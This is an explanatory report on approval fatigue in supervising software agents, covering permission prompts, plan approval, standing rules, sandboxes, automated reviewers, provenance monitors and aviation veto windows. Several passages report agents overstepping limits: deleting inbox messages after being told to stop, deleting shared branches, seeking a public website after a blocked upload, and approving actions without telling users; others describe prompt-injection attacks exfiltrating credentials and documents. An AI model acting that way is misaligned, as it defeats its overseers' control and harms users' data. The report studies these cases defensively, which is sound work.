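Computer security researchers studied this problem before software agents existed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or not install the app. In each group, 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list when installing. Only 3 percent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The researchers measured attention and understanding at one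 moment, so their results cannot show whether repetition caused either to be low.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed records of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 percent of Firefox's. One possible reason for the gap is that Firefox could remember an exception, so its users saw fewer repeats of a warning they had already dismissed. Users continued past about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's, so people evidently do not click through everything.

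In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) repeatedly showed people warnings over a five-day working week while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention declined as the warnings repeated and partly recovered between working days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and heeded the accompanying permission warnings less and less over the three weeks.

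The overnight recovery in attention indicates that at least part of the decline was habituation, a weakening of response caused by repetition itself. Someone who read less because they had learned that the software was reliable would still know that the next morning, so a night without warnings should not restore their attention.

An Android user made one decision per app and a browser user saw occasional warnings, but an agent asks for approval again at each step of a task that the user wants finished. Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in mid-2026 and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026).

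### What users of software agents report

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files or could have. Most came from pages where users report software faults, and others from social media, product forums and blogs. The researchers excluded cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

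User review was a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. A few involved both.

Zhong and colleagues connect automatic approval with fatigue, arguing that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but the damage reports record what users had switched on and seldom why. They also don't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. Automatic approval was involved in 28 percent of the reports, while Anthropic says that 25 percent of interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, start with permission checks bypassed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period. But if a quarter of all sessions ran without checks,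 one would expect roughly a quarter of the damage reports to come from those sessions even if the checks made no difference.

Uninformative prompts are a separate problem, because even rested, attentive users can miss the danger in them. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file and was prompted to approve several chained shell commands. In the worked example, a real check always caught a harmful request. If the prompt reveals the danger only half the time, an operator who really checks 90 percent of requests catches 45 percent of the harmful ones.

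Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48 percent said they read approval requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

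One interviewee, a practitioner, described the effects of both load and habit. They said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", and recalled worrying about permissions at first, then noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and only test whether the result ran.

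But by the practitioners' own account, the decline was selective. Seventy-seven percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent at unexpected requests. One interviewee had grown more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. The volunteers were describing their own behaviour, though, and people who think they check dangerous requests carefully may be wrong. Salerno and colleagues note that the share who have become less careful is probably higher than the third who admit it.

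Salerno and colleagues conclude that users may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so a tool should not treat repeated approval as evidence of what they want in future. Some proposed systems would learn a user's preferences from past clicks, and would therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as standing permission.

### What approval rates measure

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes wrote that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times, so the increase may not mean much. In both articles, the company was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check.

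Anthropic grants that most requests are probably routine, but says the 97 percent approval rate suggests that many users click through reflexively. The rate alone does not show this. The careful operator in the worked example approves 99.1 percent of requests, so a user who approves 97 percent could be reading every word.

Approval rates can be high even without human fatigue. OpenAI uses a model to decide whether Codex may take actions beyond its normal limits. In a sample of the company's internal use in March 2026, this model approved 99.1 percent of requests. Fatigue cannot explain that rate, which suggests that most of the requests were harmless, though the model could also have been too lenient. OpenAI's employees may also give their agents safer work than the public does.

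Claude Code sometimes presents a whole plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans and 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they clearly don't approve everything automatically. They may pay attention to a plan but not to a single command. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer another design or want to add a step, whereas a command that follows from an agreed plan usually needs no changes.

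Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some time bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The company's approval rate covers only the remaining prompts, so if users have silenced the most repetitive ones, it is weak evidence of how they handled those before.

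### Fatigue or justified trust

Frequent approval could show that users have correctly learned to trust the agent. In line with this, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said he would not use the output directly if the task was important. But some participants who deliberately left the checking to the AI in one situation failed to notice poor oversight in another.

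Anthropic's records of Claude Code use show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions and that users allow more autonomy as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Anthropic figures reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

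These users have moved from management by consent towards management by exception, rather than simply stopping supervision. This is a reasonable strategy for work they can undo. However, interruptions show only that the user was watching at some moments, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users also cannot interrupt in time to stop a command that does its damage in half a second.

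Code review provides a longer record of individual behaviour. An agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and a person reviews it before it goes in. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. They also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the group with the least experience to 0.79 in the group with the most.

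Yu and colleagues tested other explanations for the increase in approvals. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the increase was not due to changes becoming easier to read. The increase followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the calendar date. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, which makes a general drop in standards unlikely.

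Yu and colleagues favour habituation, because they think reviewers whose trust had grown rationally would approve more but inspect just as deeply. Their comment counts are weak evidence for this. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, and both changes would be largest among the same reviewers. The agents were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half, but this includes the time a request sat unread.

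*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes timing how long operators take to review requests. Attention may be waning if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or if review time doesn't increase when the agent's operations become more complex. Shorter reviews can also mean that operators are reading familiar commands faster. Comparing review time with complexity is a better test, because even a practised reader needs longer for a harder request. Neither measure shows whether the operator would have caught a harmful request.

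To measure whether repeated approval requests weaken checking, researchers have to plant requests they know to be harmful and see whether operators refuse fewer of them as harmless requests accumulate. Because the planted danger stays the same, improvements in the agent cannot explain a decline. Anthropic has run such a test. It hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the company was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

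Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the danger was usually visible in the text.

This is the best evidence so far that people check agents' requests less with repetition, and that the decline is larger than harmless requests would justify. It also suggests that repetition accounts for only a small part of the failure. Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. With two harmful requests, people who catch 17 percent would miss 1.66 on average, and people who catch 5 percent would miss 1.9. The worked example's starting figure of 0.9 was much higher than either rate.

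The test has weaknesses that make it hard to separate fatigue from trust. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of that prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Someone who doesn't read the prompts because they assume a research firm's test environment is safe is showing trust rather than fatigue, and in this case the trust was correct. Practitioners working on their own projects might do better, as Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they do with deletions.

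A cleaner experiment would use people's own projects, or at least work they cared about. It would randomly assign people to see the planted request after five harmless ones or after a hundred. Both groups would get the same accurate record of the agent's past errors, so they had equal grounds for trust. Some planted requests would be easy to undo and others disastrous. If people were trusting the agent sensibly, those who had answered a hundred requests would still catch the disastrous ones. If they were tired, they would miss more of both kinds and partly recover after a day off. Anthropic's test has the planted request but none of these comparisons. Vance and colleagues observed recovery after a break, but they studied warnings and app permissions.

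## Ways to ask for fewer approvals, and what each gives up

If people check less carefully as requests pile up, designers can try sending fewer requests. They can ask for approval of a whole plan, let the operator answer in advance, confine the agent so that most actions need no approval, or have another program answer. They can also keep the same number of requests and make each one more informative. Most products combine several of these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 deployed agent systems and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries, and 14 let users write rules.

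### Approving a plan instead of each step

When an operator approves a plan, they decide what the agent should achieve and roughly how. The individual commands then run without further approval. This is close to Billings's form of consent, in which pilots approve each new phase of flight.

A plan makes goal conflicts easy to spot but implementation conflicts hard to spot. Anthropic describes a user who asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a project's code). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan containing the line "delete old branches" would have looked fine to that user.

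Suppose the 200 daily requests in the earlier worked example came from ten plans, and the operator spends two minutes reading each plan, or 20 minutes a day. With so few to read, the operator might keep the original 90 percent chance of a real check. In that case, if the wording of a plan reveals a harmful step half the time, the operator catches 45 percent of harmful actions, compared with 30 percent for the tired operator who reviews each step separately. Plan approval catches fewer harmful actions than step-by-step approval if the wording reveals fewer than one harmful step in three.

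Plans also go out of date. Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot specify every permission in advance, because agents run into new sub-goals and replan as they work. An approved plan should therefore cover only the actions it names, and the agent should ask again before doing anything else. A more detailed plan gives better protection but takes longer to read. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but Anthropic has not published a count of harmful actions that ran under approved plans.

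### Standing rules written in advance

With a standing rule, the operator decides in advance how to handle a type of action. The usual choices are "allow", "ask" and "never". The operator doesn't see the actions that an "allow" rule covers, so how broad the rule is matters a great deal.

Many rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, but does not say whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a user who writes such a rule to avoid approving routine tests also allows programs that delete files or send them elsewhere.

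Rules tend to widen over time. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and that nothing systematically reduces them. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could not revoke access to a folder within a session once they had granted it.

A rule also needs something other than the agent to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

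In August 2026, Yan tested whether people without a software background could protect themselves better with enforced rules of their own. The 113 participants, all US residents recruited online, supervised the simulated day described in the previous section, in which 11 of the 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and the other seven went beyond them.

Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model sorted the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and ten went to the participant for approval. The remaining 35 wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

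The rule writers blocked about 40 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 54 percent for participants who had the model's help and 60 percent for those asked to approve every action. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the group that approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points behind the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

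Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision for later. Of the 245 overreaching actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 prompted participants for a decision, and they approved 133. Participants therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran when the agent asked.

The rule writers approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40 percent in the approve-everything group. This gap may have arisen because participants who firmly opposed an action had already ruled it out, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that cannot explain the overall result, which counts every overreaching action for every participant. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data cannot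 show the reason, though participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Before the simulated day began, participants told Yan that the assistant should never take certain actions. Their own "ask" rules later required their approval for 56 overreaching actions that they had ruled out, and they approved 24 of them.

The rules did reduce prompts, from 18 to an average of 10.9. Total time, including writing the rules, fell from 142 seconds to 129, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once. The experiment involved no real money or data, and Yan recruited some of the rule writers later without random assignment. Among the 94 participants from the original randomised recruitment, the gap with the approve-everything group was 25 points, so the later recruits did not cause it.

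Even a "never" rule depends on sorting actions correctly. Yan also built a model-based sorter that assigns an agent's tools to categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules that relied on this sorter failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have covered.

### Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox

A sandbox is an area that the operating system keeps the agent inside. In Claude Code's version, the agent can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because a hijacked agent could otherwise send out the user's private keys, or escape by tampering with files outside the project. The operator sets the boundary and answers a prompt when the agent tries to cross it. Inside the boundary, the agent can do anything without the operator seeing it, including damaging the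 project's own files.

The often repeated claim that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the feature. The article attributes the figure to "our internal usage" but does not give the number of users or sessions, the period, or the method of comparison. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeats the figure without these details. The original sentence says that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts, but the figure measures only the drop in prompts, not whether users checked the remaining ones more carefully or approved fewer harmful actions.

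In the worked example, an 84 percent cut would leave 32 requests a day instead of 200, and checking all of them would take about 11 minutes instead of 67. But suppose the operator still has only a 30 percent chance of really checking each request. If both harmful requests cross the sandbox boundary, an average of 1.4 a day still get through. If one of them stays inside the sandbox, it runs for certain and the average rises to 1.7, although the damage from that one is limited to the project folder. The sandbox lets fewer harmful requests through only if the operator checks better when there is less to check. That is plausible, but the 84 percent figure is not evidence of it.

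A sandbox also still works when the operator approves something harmful, a benefit that a count of prompts does not measure. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could have stopped it, because the request appeared to come from the user.

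Data can also leave a sandbox through connections the sandbox permits. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to those servers under an attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic then added a check on whose account each request used.

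### Leaving most decisions to an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is a model that judges the agent's proposals in the operator's place. In Claude Code's version, which Anthropic calls auto mode, actions that only read files run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged.

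Anthropic tested this two-stage check on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the harmful ones. Adding the careful stage cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4 percent but raised missed ones to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

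In the worked example, these rates mean the reviewer would miss 0.34 harmful requests a day and wrongly block 0.8 harmless ones. The careful operator missed 0.2 harmful requests a day and the tired one 1.4. Anthropic similarly concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for people who skip all checks and arguably a step back for those who check every action carefully.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Wang and colleagues consider such errors partly unavoidable, because the user's instructions often lack the information needed to decide. They also warn that hostile text capable of misleading the agent can mislead a reviewing model. To guard against this, Anthropic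 showed the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations or the files it had read. This blocks one route for hostile text, but the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

Designers also have to decide what happens to a proposal that the reviewer doubts. They can pass it to the operator. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model correctly sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight. They still approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40 percent in the group that was asked about every action. The filter therefore brought no visible improvement in catching overreach, although a session of 18 actions is too short to show how well it would prevent fatigue.

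Auto mode instead blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer way. The operator gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the test on hired testers, the reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved. It allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so passing them to the same testers would have caught about 5 percent.

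Users may not know that a reviewer is answering for them. Michael and Roesner chose the "Needs approval" setting in Anthropic's Claude chatbot and found that Claude sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. They could not turn this off without blocking the tool or removing its access. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but users can switch it off.

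### How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A person, a rule or a reviewer that judges one action at a time can approve every step of something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

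The agent may read invoices, write files, and email the auditor, so each step is permitted. But the user restricted what the attachment may contain, and its contents depend on an earlier step. If the prompt shows only the file name and the recipient, the operator can't notice the problem, however carefully they read it. A rule allowing mail to the auditor would let the message through, and so would a sandbox that approves the auditor's address.

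To detect such a sequence, a system has to record where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records every file the agent read to make a new file, along with the ancestry of those files. If the agent reads a spreadsheet of raw rows and writes report.csv, report.csv descends from the raw rows, and so does any copy of it. But a proper summary also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor must also check how the agent derived the file against the user's original restriction.

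The approval screen shows the user's restriction in the user's own words, the exact file and recipient, and a statement of how the file was made: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Links let the operator inspect the events behind that statement. The screen does not indicate whether the action breaks the restriction, so the operator still has to decide.

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. That gave 960 decisions in total, including 120 on harmful requests for each screen.

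| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33.2 seconds |

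Harmful approvals fell by more than half from the simplest screen to the consequence screen. Most of that drop came from supplying more information, and the effect of arranging that information around the consequence is uncertain. Compared with the log, the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95 percent credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen, so one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

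The consequence screen does not reduce the number of requests, and it takes twice as long as the simple one. At 33 seconds each, two hundred decisions would take about 110 minutes. The screen is therefore most useful for the few requests left after a sandbox or reviewer has handled the rest. Hossain and colleagues point out that harmful requests are rarer in real use than in their study, which makes consent fatigue a greater risk.

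### When a request goes unanswered

Under management by consent, an unanswered request should remain unapproved. If the action goes ahead when a timer runs out, the arrangement becomes management by exception. Yan suggests such a countdown only for reversible actions.

Designers can apply the same principle when a reviewer or rule gives no answer. Yan's permission software shows a prompt when a rule is missing, a connection fails or a classification is uncertain. Anthropic's software ends the process if auto mode reaches its limit on blocked actions and nobody is there to ask. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" if its records are incomplete. In a test that blocked unknown cases, the agent completed only 77 percent of legitimate tasks when records were missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to the operator with a statement of what is missing.

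An agent waiting for approval can do other work that does not depend on the answer, but it should not look for another way to do the same thing. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

A late approval can also be dangerous, because the situation may have changed. In the earlier descent example, the flight management system has to recalculate the late descent and show the new path before accepting the approval. For software agents, Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval apply only to the exact action the operator reviewed, with a new check if any detail changes. An agent should also ask before the first step that is hard to undo. If it asks halfway through moving a database, an unanswered prompt may leave the data split between two places.

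### Fewer harmful actions or only fewer prompts

Automated enforcement has the most direct evidence of reducing harm. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models on tasks containing planted instructions, with 120 malicious runs for each model. When every request was approved, the models carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 runs. When the monitor blocked the requests it flagged or could not assess, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Completed legitimate tasks fell only slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106 out of 120. Because the baseline was an operator who approves everything, the study does not show that the monitor does better than a careful one. The researchers also designed the attacks and gave the monitor complete records.

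Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under auto mode. This is evidence about actual harm, but Anthropic does not say what share of each kind of session it flagged. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rates of harm would be equal. Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes, so the riskier work may have gone through manual approval.

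Anthropic also reports that in an outside evaluation, none of the 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded when the same models ran without any checks, so the test gives little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

In a simulation, operators approved fewer harmful actions when they saw consequence-oriented prompts, mainly because the prompts gave them more information, but there is no evidence that this approach reduces the number of prompts. Sandboxing has been reported to reduce prompts, with a published figure. There is no such figure for harmful actions, although a sandbox's limits on file and network access prevent some harm whatever the operator approves. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced prompts but let more overreaching actions run. For plan approval, Anthropic has published only how often users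 reject plans, which doesn't measure the reduction in either prompts or harmful actions.

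## How long a veto window has to be

The veto window is the time between the announcement of an action and its automatic execution. It has to be long enough for the operator to work out what the automation is about to do, but not so long that the action may come too late to help. Aircraft designers have been choosing the length of these windows for decades, mostly for emergencies, and investigators have measured how pilots respond.

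### From announcement to veto

The airliner in the earlier example could announce its descent and start down after a countdown unless the pilot vetoes it. To stop a descent into other traffic, the pilot has to notice the announcement, understand which altitude the aircraft is leaving and when, decide whether that conflicts with the controller's latest instruction, and press the right key. A pilot on a call to the cabin may never notice the announcement. Another pilot may notice but need several seconds to find the relevant page, and may then hesitate, unsure whether the automation is wrong.

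The chance of a timely veto is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance that the remaining steps fit the window:

P(timely veto) = P(notice) × P(T ≤ W)

T is the time an operator needs to understand, decide and act after noticing, and W is the length of the window. The formula assumes that operators who notice at all notice immediately.

In an invented example, operators notice 90 percent of announcements. Their response times follow a lognormal distribution (the logarithms of the times form a bell curve), so most responses are fairly quick and a few are much slower. The median is 8 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.5, so about one response in six takes more than 13 seconds and one in forty takes more than 21.

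For a 10-second window, the natural logarithm of 10/8 is 0.223. Dividing by 0.5 puts the window 0.446 standard deviations above the median, and 67.2 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 60.5 percent.

| Veto window | Operators who finish in time, if they notice | Chance of a timely veto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17.4 percent | 15.6 percent |
| 10 seconds | 67.2 percent | 60.5 percent |
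| 20 seconds | 96.7 percent | 87.0 percent |
| 40 seconds | 99.9 percent | 89.9 percent |

With a 5-second window, the manufacturer can truthfully claim that the operator may veto any action, but operators would stop fewer than one faulty action in six. If a designer timed some operators and set the window at their median time of 8 seconds, operators would stop more faulty actions but still miss 55 percent of them.

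Beyond 20 seconds, extra time hardly helps, because most of the remaining failures happen when operators never notice. Doubling the window to 40 seconds adds three percentage points to the success rate. Keeping it at 20 seconds and raising the chance of noticing to 99 percent, perhaps with a sound, adds nearly nine.

The result is also sensitive to small delays. If the operator looks up three seconds late, a 10-second window shrinks to 7 seconds and the chance of a veto drops from 60.5 to 35.5 percent. If the proposal is harder to understand and the median response time doubles to 16 seconds, a 10-second window works no better than a 5-second window did before.

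All these figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone who finishes in time decides correctly. Olson and Sarter's pilots often approved faulty proposals that they had noticed and considered.

### How pilots respond to collision warnings

Pilots responding to collision warnings are among the best-documented examples of people working through these steps under time pressure. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain that it gives a spoken warning, "traffic, traffic", 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision. If the danger grows, it issues a command such as "climb, climb" 15 to 35 seconds before the collision. The pilot should then disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

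Nothing happens until the pilot acts, so this is not a veto. But the pilot still has to notice the command, understand it, decide and act. Conditions favour a quick response because the command is loud and short, an earlier warning usually precedes it, and pilots train for it.

The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots would begin to respond within five seconds, then accelerate upwards or downwards at 0.25 g until they reached 1,500 feet per minute. Kuchar and Drumm checked this against radar data recorded in the Boston area between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13 percent of responses to climb commands were as fast and as strong as assumed. In another 63 percent, pilots responded in the right direction but more slowly or gently. In 24 percent, they went the opposite way.

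Some of the 87 percent of pilots may not have been slow. A pilot may have responded on time but too gently. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some pilots who went the opposite way had seen the other aircraft and decided that the command was unnecessary. Many flights near Boston operate under visual procedures, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by looking at them.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) reached similar results in a larger European study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace, collected by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic there. They examined 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds. Of those that could be assessed, pilots had correctly followed 38 percent by the eight-second mark. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots had correctly followed 55 percent by the 12-second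 mark.

The eight-second test is harsh. A pilot flying level who responds after exactly five seconds, as the designers assumed, needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute and so fails by 0.1 seconds. The radar data also updated only every four seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for the pilot's reaction time and the limits on acceleration. Airbus, citing EUROCONTROL, says more than 40 percent of commands were not correctly followed, which is still a large share.

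Extra time improved compliance with some commands much more than others. Most commands told pilots to level off, and pilots correctly followed 43 percent of these at eight seconds and 63 percent at twelve. The share moving the opposite way fell from 42 to 19 percent, which suggests that many pilots counted as disobeying at eight seconds hadn't yet stopped their climb or descent. But pilots followed only 22 percent of commands to climb at eight seconds and 21 percent at twelve. Extra seconds do not help if the pilot has decided to make a gentler manoeuvre or not to comply.

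Sight of the other aircraft cannot explain all of this either. Pilots are less likely to see each other at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster, yet above 29,000 feet they correctly followed only 4 of 28 climb commands at eight seconds. The study did not investigate the reasons.

Pilots did better in experiments. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found full compliance in 68 percent of runs. Full compliance rose when the aircraft carried out the command automatically, but the share of time in compliance fell greatly when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have been quick to intervene because such a climb looks like steering towards the danger, though Pritchett and Fleming's summary of the results gives no cause.

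The results suggest caution about basing a veto window on the five seconds in the TCAS design. Pilots often miss that target with a simple command they have rehearsed, and a veto usually requires them to judge a plan as well. However, radar records when the aircraft moved rather than when the pilot's hand first moved, so a pilot who only had to press a veto key could finish sooner.

### What each second of waiting costs

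The Flight Safety Foundation quotes US aviation authorities as warning that a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate" the protection TCAS provides. The design figures for the manoeuvre show how quickly that protection can be lost.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will collide in 25 seconds. One of them can climb automatically after a veto window, and the other does nothing. Once the climb starts, the aircraft takes about three seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute and then gains 25 feet every second. The table combines these climb figures with the response times from the invented example.

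| Veto window | Height gained before the aircraft meet | Chance of a timely veto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 461 feet | 15.6 percent |
| 7 seconds | 411 feet | 35.5 percent |
| 10 seconds | 336 feet | 60.5 percent |
| 20 seconds | 86 feet | 87.0 percent |

In Kuchar and Drumm's illustration of the system, the climb has to produce at least 400 feet of separation. That takes about 17.6 seconds, so the aircraft can wait at most 7.4 seconds before starting. With that window, the pilot has a little more than one chance in three of vetoing a wrong climb. A 20-second window gives the pilot a realistic chance to veto but leaves the two aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically, which safety analysts count as a near collision if they are also within 500 feet horizontally.

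The longest usable window is the time left before the harm minus the time the action needs to work. The designer can lengthen it with a faster manoeuvre or an earlier announcement. To give pilots a 20-second window and still reach 400 feet of separation, the automation would have to announce the climb about 38 seconds before the predicted collision. Predictions that far ahead are less reliable because aircraft may turn or level off, so more of the announced climbs would be unnecessary. Pilots who receive many needless alerts may start to ignore them, and TCAS was already issuing a command about once every 116 flight hours near Boston.

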